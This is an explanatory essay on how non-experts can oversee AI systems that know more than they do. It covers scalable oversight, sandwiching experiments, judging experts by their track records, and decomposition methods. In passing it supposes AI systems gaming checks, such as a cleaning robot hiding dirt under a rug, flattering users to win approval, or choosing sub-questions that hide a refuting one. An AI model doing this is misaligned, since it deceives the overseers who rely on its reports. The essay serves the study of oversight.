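# How Non-Experts Can Oversee AI Systems That Know More Than They Do

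## What it means to check work one could not do

Non-expert oversight means supervising an AI system that knows more about the task than the supervisor does. Suppose an editor with no medical training at a health-information website has to decide whether to publish an AI system's answer to a reader's question about two drugs. The answer is clear and polite, and it cites studies. The editor can confirm that the studies exist and that the answer doesn't contradict itself. But the recommended dose may be dangerous for someone with weak kidneys, or researchers may have abandoned the cited finding ten years ago, and the editor couldn't detect either problem from the answer alone.

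*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) asks whether a group of non-clinicians could get a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text, of the kind behind chatbots) to give only appropriate medical advice, without ever consulting a clinician or the medical literature. A large model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with plenty of debunked research and uninformed social-media posts. It has quite likely absorbed the right answer too, but the person asking can't tell whether the model has given it.

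The *overseer* is the person or system that approves, rejects or rewards an AI system's work. Developers now use AI systems as overseers too. A *non-expert* is an overseer who could neither do the work nor judge it reliably unaided. The term describes an overseer's relation to a particular task, not their intelligence or education, so a cardiologist approving a tax filing is a non-expert.

Non-experts can usually contribute some idea of what they want. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract lacks the lawyer's legal knowledge but knows the deal, which the lawyer does not. But that idea can be vague. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) treats the typical user of a coding model as someone who can neither fully specify the intended program nor reliably verify the finished one.

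### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

Research on this problem mostly goes under the name *scalable oversight*, a term whose meaning has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for a shortage of supervision. In the paper's example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot would ideally reward it according to how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training run, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug would pass that check, even though the user would be unhappy after a full inspection.

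"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers how to train a cleaning robot when the user can judge whether an office is clean and lacks only the time to check every attempt thoroughly. In one of the paper's proposals, the robot sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts, but its score still depends on all of them. It must therefore learn which easily observed signals predict the user's thorough evaluation, and when they stop doing so. As a first experiment, the paper suggests showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts and measuring how much the learning slows down.

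Six years later, Bowman and colleagues used the name for the different problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisors at most of what a task requires. These supervisors may misjudge the system's work even when they have plenty of time to check it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two definitions side by side. Other recent work conflates them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, credits the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, although that paper's cleaning robot is not such a system. The 2022 sense is the relevant one for non-experts, because a method that makes better use of an expert's time does not, by itself, help someone without expertise. Scalable oversight in this sense is still largely a research programme,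 and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Volume, length and background

An overseer can fall short in several ways that call for different remedies. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two practical reasons for scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some of what AI systems do is too complex to evaluate easily. Its examples of complex work include summaries of whole books, complicated computer code and weather forecasts. These seem to combine two different problems, since a book is long but readable, while a weather forecast can be short and still mean nothing to someone who doesn't know meteorology. Distinguishing three kinds of shortfall is more useful.

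One is *volume*. The overseer could judge any single item, but there are too many to judge them all. Mathematics is in this position now. AI has made papers easy to write, but refereeing them still takes a lot of work, according to *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about mathematics and AI. The post also charts a search for counterexamples in 656 papers from before August 2026. In about 6% of them a central claim needed reworking, and someone has to find the time to catch such errors. Research laboratories face a similar problem with the code and experiments that AI systems now produce, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on how to scale human oversight to that quantity.

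Another is *length*, where the reasoning is too long to follow. An overseer may understand each step of a ten-thousand-step argument, yet by step 6,000 have forgotten what step 40 assumed. Length differs from volume because sampling stops working. Reading one in ten of a batch of separate contracts gives a fair estimate of how good the rest are, but checking one in ten steps of a proof reveals little about its conclusion, since a single error in an unread step leaves the conclusion unproven.

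The last is *background*. The overseer never acquired the knowledge an expert would use to judge the work. The health editor has this problem. The drug answer might be only four easy sentences, but extra hours would help only if the editor spent them learning pharmacology. Even study may not be enough, since some of what experts know is tacit, which means they use it without having put it into words.

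The two tasks in Bowman and colleagues' experiment show how easily a lack of time gets confused with a lack of knowledge. In one, participants answered exam questions that often required specialised knowledge. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a short story of roughly 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. People do badly on both tasks without help. But the reader is a stand-in for a busy expert and would do fine with another half hour, whereas the exam-taker lacks background knowledge. A method that helps one of them won't necessarily help the other.

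### How far apart experts and non-experts are

GPQA, a question set that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, gives a rough measure of the shortfall in background knowledge. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions designed so that a web search would not answer them. Other experts in the same field then tried the questions, as did skilled people from outside it, who could use the web. The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the non-experts did about nine percentage points better than chance. They did so even though Rein's team offered large bonuses for correct answers and they spent more than 35 minutes on the average question.

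The experts' 65% partly reflects faulty questions and the experts' own mistakes. In about a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the question's author, they later described a mistake they had made, and discounting these mistakes would raise agreement to 74%. The expert and non-expert figures both cover the full collection of questions, before any filtering. Companies usually test their models on a selection of 198 "diamond" questions from that collection. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), expert validators answered these questions correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did, so the selection itself accounts for part of the gap between experts and non-experts on the diamond set.

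Models have since gone past both groups. Artificial Analysis puts the model GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the diamond questions, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have clustered near the top. The human and machine figures come from different sets of questions, so one should not be subtracted from the other. A non-expert overseer who looked everything up and overruled the model at each disagreement would make the results far worse. It would be more useful to pick out the few answers in a hundred that are wrong, but GPQA did not test whether anyone can do that, because its participants answered questions from scratch. Judging an answer that comes with an explanation is a different task, because the explanation might help a reader understand the answer or might persuade the reader to accept an error.

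### When checking is easier than doing

All non-expert oversight relies on the hope that judging work takes less skill than producing it. Sometimes this is true. Someone might spend an hour failing to solve a hard sudoku, yet anyone who can read digits can check a completed grid in a minute or two by confirming that each row, column and box contains every number from one to nine. The rules are short and complete, so a grid that passes is correct regardless of how the solver arrived at it or whether they were trying to cheat.

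Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about as hard, and harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet ("eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose but years to test. Wei counts a large website such as Instagram as easy to check, since a team of engineers needs years to build it and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. That example is weaker than it looks, because a layperson can see that photographs load but can't tell by clicking around whether the site leaks its users' passwords, which is also part of whether it works.

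Computer science offers some support for the hope that checking work is easier than doing it, though less than people tend to think. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and most theorists believe that for some of these problems no computer can find a solution quickly. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief leaves open how many real tasks are easier to check than to do. Checking can also be harder than doing. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

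One reply is that an overseer doesn't have to accept every program. If it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the overseer can send it back and ask for one that obviously will. This is a good reply, and a lot of ordinary delegation works that way. It also helps that a flaw, once found, is often easy to demonstrate. A security expert who claims to have found a hole in some software can prove it by breaking in. But the overseer must be able to tell a program that is obviously fine from one that only looks that way. Peer review works without much of this ability because nobody expects referees to catch every error. The standard has to be much higher if whoever produced the work is looking for mistakes that the overseer will miss.

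A diagnosis is among the harder kinds of work to check. A doctor checking one asks which other illnesses would produce the same symptoms, which of them the tests rule out, and whether any expected finding is missing. Those questions are most of the work of making the diagnosis. A layperson can check that the stated reasons are consistent, but the reasons for a wrong diagnosis can also be consistent if they leave out the illness the patient actually has. The course of the disease will eventually show whether the diagnosis was right, possibly too late for the patient. Research plans are even harder to check, because their value depends on the results of future experiments and on how they compare with alternatives that nobody wrote down.

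People can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases spare a programmer from reading the code line by line. But this preparation takes expertise, so a non-expert who marks a mathematics paper with an answer key is applying the judgement of whoever wrote the key.

### What a verdict is for

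An overseer's verdict can decide whether a single piece of work is used, as when an editor publishes an answer about a drug or holds it back. The harm from a mistake is then limited to that one answer, and an overseer in doubt can refuse the work. Speed also matters, because an AI system that waits a day for each approval is not much use.

Developers also collect many overseers' verdicts and use them to train the model to produce more of what won approval. Often they first train a second model to predict the verdicts, so that each human judgement affects far more outputs than the human ever saw. The overseers' errors affect the training too. Random errors partly cancel out, but a consistent bias, such as favouring confident answers with citations, can teach the model to produce more answers of that kind.

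Wei's "verifier's law", which concerns this second job, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the results. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and can check one in seconds. If that is right, AI systems will improve fastest on tasks like the sudoku, where non-experts could already judge the results with little trouble, and human judgement will remain the main training signal on tasks more like the diagnosis.

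### Testing oversight by sandwiching

In a *sandwiching* experiment, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts then assess the result. Bowman and colleagues took the design from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The name refers to the model's ability at the chosen task, which lies between that of most people and that of specialists. The non-experts use the oversight technique under study to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from specialists or anything specialists have written. They stop once they are convinced that the model is doing the task properly. The specialists then compare the outcome with what the same model achieves under their own careful supervision. The researchers revise the technique and repeat the experiment, hoping to find one that non-experts can get right on the first attempt without anyone checking their work. In the first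 such experiment, people who simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided, though they still made many mistakes. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies the design to software. A user without programming expertise works with a model on a document that sets out what a program should do, and an expert who did not help write it judges how well it matches what the user wanted.

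The design needs a top layer of people who can still tell good work from bad. Where models outperform the specialists, researchers can use an existing answer key instead, as Bowman and colleagues did for convenience in their first experiment. This works for exam questions but not for research plans, which have no answer key.

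## Judging the expert instead of the work

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work can still consider whether to trust its source. Most people choose a surgeon or a mechanic this way. Philosophers use the term *novice/expert problem* for the question of how a layperson can reasonably decide which of several claimed experts to believe. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

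The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers published in 1985 and 1991 that laypeople's trust in experts is blind, because they lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and are badly placed to weigh them. He didn't deny that people learn from experts. A patient can come to know that a mole is harmless because a competent doctor says so. But the patient seems to have no good reason to believe this doctor over another who says the opposite.

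Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson can lack the expert's reasons and still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. Suppose someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a bystander describe the passing traffic. The descriptions seem believable until the listener looks up and sees that the bystander is blindfolded. The listener has learned nothing new about the traffic but now has an excellent reason to stop believing the bystander. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use when two experts disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of these work much worse than others for judging AI systems.

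### Arguments and agreement

Goldman calls most steps in an expert's argument *esoteric*, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. The layperson also can't tell how well the steps support the conclusion, but can watch how experts respond to each other's objections. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who keeps leaving objections unanswered. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too.

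Fluency and ready rebuttals are very weak evidence that a single AI system's answer is correct. Fluency indicates knowledge only if it is hard to fake without knowledge, and a language model can write fluently about a drug whether or not the dose is right. It can also argue against almost any objection, including a correct one, so a health editor who challenges the dose and gets a prompt, courteous defence has learned almost nothing about whether it is right. A lay judge who hears two AI systems attack each other's answers may learn more.

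Agreement from other experts looks more promising, but Goldman asks the reader to imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. Probability theory shows why. Suppose experts A and B both accept a claim, H. Their agreement should move a listener according to how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false, and that ratio is the product of two others:

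[P(A accepts H, if H is true) ÷ P(A accepts H, if H is false)] × [P(B accepts H, if A does and H is true) ÷ P(B accepts H, if A does and H is false)]

The left-hand bracket measures what A's opinion is worth alone, and the right-hand bracket measures what B adds to it. If B is as likely to follow A into a false belief as a true one, the right-hand bracket equals 1 and B adds nothing, even if B follows A only 40% of the time. To add something, B must be less likely to agree when A is wrong than when A is right, though B can still depend partly on A. B might have run a separate experiment, for example, or looked hard for errors in A's reasoning.

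A second AI model's endorsement of a claim is weaker evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an editor thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false and consults two models, each of which endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. A second raises it to 94% if the models make their mistakes independently, but leaves it at 80% if the second model simply reproduces the first one's answers. If, of the claims the first model endorses, the second also endorses 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, the probability rises only to about 86%.

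Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a wrong dose that appears on many websites may turn up in all of them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman answered that experts in one field very often share influences, so independence is a poor default. It looks even worse for models with overlapping training data. Asking the same model several times can expose a random error, but a model that has learned something false may well repeat it every time.

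### Credentials and interests

Degrees, licences and good reviews from other experts are evidence too, though Goldman points out that they partly reflect agreement among experts. An examining board certifies trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the board itself accepts. An AI system's closest equivalent to a degree is a benchmark score. GPT-6 Astra's high GPQA score shows that it can answer multiple-choice science questions, but the editor wants to know whether it gives good advice to a patient with weak kidneys. People who pass a pharmacology exam have usually had years of training that the exam doesn't test. It isn't clear how much a model's exam results imply about its other work.

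Experts also endorse AI systems directly. Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* describes how the company previewed its forecasting model for a group of experts. One was a leading hurricane specialist who had once suggested in a paper that cyclone path predictions might have reached their limit. He called the model's performance "potentially revolutionary". He is a real expert, but the public has his appraisal from the company that built the model.

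A source's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover than its competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about cancer can use this difference when deciding how far to trust a report, though it doesn't prove that the company reports were wrong, since companies may have picked more promising drugs to study. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to notice.

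An AI system has no salary or career to protect, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) lists among AI's possible advantages over human authorities. But the company that trains the system has a product to sell, and training on users' approval can favour answers that please them. This gives an overseer reason to be cautious about AI systems in general, though it helps less in choosing between two systems whose developers are under the same commercial pressure.

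### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a layperson's best evidence, but using it seems circular. Laypeople don't know the right answers, so they apparently can't tell how often an expert has been right.

He answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and checkable by anyone at another. His example is the prediction that Santa Fe, New Mexico, will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day will be able to see the answer. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can conclude that the astronomer has some special method, without knowing what it is. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether a repair has worked. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor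 picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. Once a few experts have proved themselves, laypeople have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

This evidence applies to AI systems better than the other four kinds do, because it doesn't depend on how a system reaches its answers or whether it resembles a human expert. But the outcomes have to become public soon enough to be useful.

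Hurricane forecasting meets these conditions unusually well. The US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast of where each storm will go and how strong it will be, and within days everyone can see what the storm did. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that the Center's forecasters began evaluating Google DeepMind's experimental AI model in real time in June 2025. According to Semafor's *Google weather AI's 'gobsmacking' hurricane forecasts* (2025), the model was the best of 11 that season and also outperformed the official forecast.

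It did so again in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6. DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A reader who knows no meteorology can conclude from this record that the model is very good at predicting where hurricanes go.

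That conclusion doesn't extend even to how strong the hurricanes will be. On strength, DeepMind's model did only about as well as the official forecast, and a tool that combines the best models and corrects their biases beat them both. In 2025 the European Centre's AI model forecast tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of strength were worse than a simple historical baseline because it vastly underestimated how intense storms would get. Anyone who had trusted it on strength because of its record on tracks would have been badly misled. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third in tests on the previous season, but the correction doesn't yet apply to the sets of multiple forecasts that professionals prefer.

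DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026. But the model's track jumped around from one forecast to the next, while the Center moved its forecast steadily eastward and, in Franklin's view, homed in on the right track sooner. Lowry explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency, because officials have to decide on evacuations and can't keep reversing themselves. Human forecasters still make the final call, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A layperson can compare average errors, but it took someone like Franklin to see that they leave out how steady the forecasts are and how soon they settle on the right track.

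### Does using the evidence take expertise?

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) argues that something like this happens with all five kinds of evidence. They are the right things to look for, but in a serious dispute only an expert can use them reliably.

A track record can be hard for a layperson to judge. If new brake pads work well, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Comparing with friends' experience won't settle it, because friends drive differently and on different roads. In public disputes, experts may not agree on what happened. Some research links the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall during recessions. A layperson can hardly judge specialists by their past predictions if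 the specialists can't settle whether those predictions came true.

Agreement among experts is also hard for an outsider to judge. Scientists have to rely on one another, and a biologist who accepts evolution partly on trust is doing nothing wrong. An outsider therefore needs specialist knowledge to tell how much reliance is healthy in a particular field. Both sides in the dispute over climate change can name people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of having been bought. Levy compares a layperson who tries to decide such a dispute to an expert who makes confident pronouncements outside their own field, a practice philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. If the expert is unreliable there, the layperson will be no more reliable.

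Levy thinks people use Goldman's evidence to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust a person with a degree from one, and a climate sceptic reasons the same way but starts by trusting different institutions. Checking credentials more carefully won't correct either of them if the institutions they trust are unreliable.

Levy uses ChatGPT to illustrate how a layperson might judge a track record. People who have no idea how a language model works can still tell when it breaks down, since it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But an overseer should worry about failures that are harder to spot, such as a dangerous answer about a drug that reads exactly like a good one.

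One reply comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that ordinary citizens can rank experts, often with a simple web search for their credentials, but that political division keeps them from doing it. Johnny Brennan is more guarded and suggests that people could choose experts better if they paid attention to how they choose. Levy himself grants that deciding between two finished answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, since the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. One of his reviewers proposed looking for long-standing links of training and citation, which real experts have and isolated dissenters lack. Levy accepts that this would expose cranks, but not well-funded imitators who can recruit people with real credentials.

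The objection seems strongest where somebody is working to keep a dispute alive, as the tobacco industry did by paying for research into the rarer causes of lung cancer. It is much weaker against hurricane forecasts, because nobody disputes where the storm went. Levy's own remedy draws on how governments and trade associations found ways to vouch for goods when towns grew too large for buyers to know their sellers personally. He would like similar institutions to make the visible signs of expertise match actual reliability, and Franklin's error tables do roughly that for weather models. Laypeople still have to trust Franklin, but he didn't build the model, and other people can check his arithmetic.

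### Cognitive islands

Some fields may offer a layperson nothing to check. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a *cognitive island* if non-experts have no test for expertise in it and it has no links to another field where they do have one. Weather forecasting isn't an island, since anyone can see whether it rained. Particle physics isn't one either. A layperson may have no way to test a particle physicist directly, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and their reactors visibly work. Experts can also vouch for one another through longer chains of fields. Nguyen thinks the most likely true islands are morality and art, perhaps along with philosophy, and he allows that other fields come close. One example is high finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders could in principle have checked but in practice found nearly impenetrable.

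On a cognitive island, only an expert can recognise an expert. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are useless, because only people who don't need them can identify them. Nguyen thinks this overlooks people who know something about the subject but aren't experts. A student who knows some philosophy may notice that an adviser's arguments are, on reflection, repeatedly better than the student's own. That is a good reason to think the adviser knows more, even though the student relied on their own judgement throughout.

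The same process can go badly wrong for people with poor judgement, who will be impressed by advisers who share their mistakes and then become more confident in those mistakes. Nguyen calls the result a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that a bad starting point and no outside check are enough to produce it, even without laziness or bad faith. An overseer who picks an AI adviser on ethics because its answers sound right is in this position. Some have proposed listening to everybody without filtering. In computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner, this helped only on the assumption that confident people are more likely to be right. That assumption is doubtful for people, and AI systems can sound confident about anything.

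### Buying work one cannot judge

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth warns against taking much comfort from how often people successfully hire experts for work they can't do themselves. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert can't make the client understand that this is impossible. Wentworth fears that developers will be like this client if they hand AI systems *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They may ask for something confused, or accept work that looks right but is wrong.

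Critics answered that the same argument would imply that ordinary delegation fails. Most office work is delegated thinking, and delegation succeeds because it's usually easier to confirm that a job is done well than to do it. Apple, for example, sells iPhones that work even though Tim Cook couldn't have designed one.

Wentworth replied that non-experts usually get good results because they are buying something fairly standard, such as a simple will, and because other experts can recognise bad work even if the client can't. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work. His counterexample is an uncle in the septic business who paid for a custom app to keep track of customers and got a slow, buggy mess. The uncle could see that it was slow, but he had no way to pick out a competent developer beforehand, and he couldn't afford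 to keep buying complete apps until he got a good one.

His opponents also had good examples. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon without understanding rockets, because the result would have been plain to everyone. Louis XV of France couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine in the same way, since nobody had a standard method for testing whether a medicine worked. Both sides accept that non-experts can safely buy what they can test, but they disagree about how much important work non-experts can test.

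This suggests that an overseer can more safely approve an AI system's routine contract than its novel research plan, at least where lawyers have already settled what such a contract should contain. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives one reason for some optimism: the difficulty is widespread, so many industries would profit from a good way to evaluate AI systems' work, and many people will try to find one. But it adds that errors in those industries may do less harm than errors in alignment research, and that the solutions may come too late for alignment research.

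### When to defer to an AI system

An overseer may decide that an AI system is more reliable than they are. Philosophers have only recently begun to ask what follows from that, and Lange names Rico Hauswald and Wolkenstein among the few others who have approached the question through work on expertise. One position, which Lange calls *AI preemptionism*, is that the system's verdict should entirely replace the overseer's own reasons. The argument for it is that if the system is right more often, mixing in a worse judge's opinion can be expected to make the results worse.

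Lange rejects this position for three main reasons. A system with an impressive record can look infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know. Systems that shape what people read can also make it hard for them to notice that they are trusting the wrong source. And a doctor who adopts a system's unexplained diagnosis gives up their own reasons without getting new ones.

He proposes that an AI system's verdict should count as a weighty reason alongside the overseer's own. In practice, the overseer should defer unless one of four conditions holds:

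- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the overseer knows something relevant that the system plausibly didn't take into account

Conditional deference is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, because the overseer defers when none of the conditions holds. The difference between the two matters most for people with substantial knowledge, such as the Center's forecasters. Lange also hopes that conditional deference will keep experts from losing their skills, but this doesn't benefit non-experts, who never had those skills.

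Non-experts can still use parts of the rule. The health editor may know that the reader who asked about the two drugs has kidney disease, and that nobody told the AI system. The editor can recognize that this might matter without knowing any pharmacology. But Levy's objection applies again when the editor has to spot a recurring error in the system's advice on doses. Lange concludes that few current systems deserve even this qualified deference. Narrow systems come closest, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical trials and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

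## Splitting a task into parts a non-expert can judge

Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) uses the phrase for how a scientific community divides its members among rival approaches to a problem. In his main example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all sensibly choose them. The community never finds the structure, because only the models would have revealed it.

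In one version of his mathematics, each extra person working on a method raises its chance of success by less than the person before. If n people use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the limit that chance approaches as more people join and k sets how quickly it gets there. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, p is 60% for the photographs and 30% for the models, and only one of the two methods can work. If all the chemists use the photographs, they have a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 57 use the photographs and 43 use the models, the chance is 83%. Ambition can lead chemists close to this result without a planner. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance at a prize, some chemists will move to the less crowded method to improve their own odds. With these numbers they would settle at 72 on the photographs and 28 on the models, for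 an 81% chance of finding the structure.

Kitcher's chemists know each method's prospects beforehand. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes a later kind of model, in which scientists learn an approach's value only by exploring it. Kitcher also assumes that the chemists will recognise the right structure once somebody has it, which a non-expert overseer usually can't do. But people can also divide up the work of recognising a right answer. Each person judges one piece of the question, and someone combines their judgements into a verdict.

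### How decomposition works

*Decomposition* is a way to answer a question that is too long or too hard for one person to judge. Someone splits it into sub-questions that are easier than the original and whose answers would help settle it. Different people or AI systems answer these, each seeing only their own sub-question and the material that comes with it. Someone then uses those answers to answer the original question. Anyone who finds a sub-question too hard can split it again, which produces a tree with the original question at the top and directly answerable ones at the bottom.

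Each judge sees only part of the task, because if every judge had to read everything, the method could never handle more than one person can read.

Suppose an AI system tells the health editor that a trial shows a new drug prevents heart attacks. The trial's report counts 60 heart attacks among 1,000 patients on the drug and 90 among 1,000 on a placebo. The researchers lost touch with 80 of the drug patients and 20 of the placebo patients. The claim might split like this:

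| Sub-question | Can a layperson settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the report state that chance decided who got the drug? | Yes, by reading it |
| Did the researchers name heart attacks as their main outcome before the trial began? | Usually, by comparing the report with the trial's public registration |
| Is 60 in 1,000 a third less than 90 in 1,000? | Yes, with a calculator |
| How many patients went missing from each group? | Yes, by counting |
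| Could the missing patients explain the difference? | No, this takes knowledge of the disease and the drug |
| Did the researchers use the right statistical test? | No, this takes a statistician |
| Did both groups get the same care apart from the drug? | Only in part, since a doctor would know which differences matter |
| Does this list leave out anything important? | No, this takes someone who knows how trials go wrong |

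If 30 of the missing drug patients had heart attacks and none of the missing placebo patients did, the two groups would be level. The editor can check that arithmetic but can't judge how likely the scenario is. Splitting the question again might produce "Does this drug have side effects that make people with weak hearts stop taking it?" That question is narrower, but answering it still takes medical expertise.

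This is still useful, because a doctor can answer one narrow question faster than they can assess a whole trial, and the editor now knows what to ask. The last row is harder to deal with, because whoever writes the sub-questions decides what gets checked, and an AI system that writes them might leave out the one whose answer would refute its claim.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns decomposition into a method for training AI systems, called *iterated amplification*. A person works with several copies of a model. At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no help and can answer only simple questions. The model learns to imitate those answers. The person then splits a slightly harder question into simple ones, gives these to copies of the model and combines their answers. The model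 learns to produce the combined answer directly, and its improved copies help the person with still harder questions.

At every stage, the person and the copies of the model together should do a little better than one copy alone, so the model can learn from their combined answers. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero improve in a similar way, but the rules of the game determine who won. In iterated amplification, the only standard is the person's way of splitting questions and combining answers. A second model learns to imitate how the person does this, to save the person's time.

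Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five mathematical puzzles. In one, a table sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the model has to say where a number ends up after, say, 40 moves. The question splits into where the number ends up after 20 moves and where the resulting number ends up after 20 more. The model learned all five puzzles nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions.

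A short computer program split the tasks in these experiments, so the results show that the training can work if good decompositions are available. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real problems. They support the claim that people can with an example, comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The comparison splits into usefulness, cost and risks, and cost splits further into questions such as what similar projects cost to build. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much disruption a city should put up with. They point out that the model can learn from the collaboration even if it is very inefficient, for example if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. Human organisations also often do much better than individuals.

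But an organisation usually has someone who knows what to ask, and this method also needs a human who does. The trained model also doesn't keep the tree of sub-questions and may reach its answers quite differently, so an overseer who doubts an answer can't look up the sub-answers behind it.

### Film reviews and novels

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An Ought employee read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether or not the claim was true, the employee then argued for it using subclaims and short quotations. Another reader added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to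 be true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all of its steps did.

Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable scoring rule, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. It was therefore right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose that scoring rule after seeing the data, and accuracy under another rule was 55%. Arguments with subclaims also didn't clearly do better than single-step arguments with a few quotations.

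Judges were bad at noticing when evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short rebuttal. Under the scoring rule Ought used to study the method's mistakes, the method accepted nine false claims, and missing evidence had misled the judges in eight of them.

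In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used decomposition to train an OpenAI model to summarise whole books. A program cut each book into passages and the model summarised each one. The program then joined groups of these summaries, the model summarised the groups, and so on until one summary was left. People compared pairs of the model's summaries and chose the better one, looking only at the text that went into that step, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that judgements from people who had read the book would each have cost more than 50 times as much.

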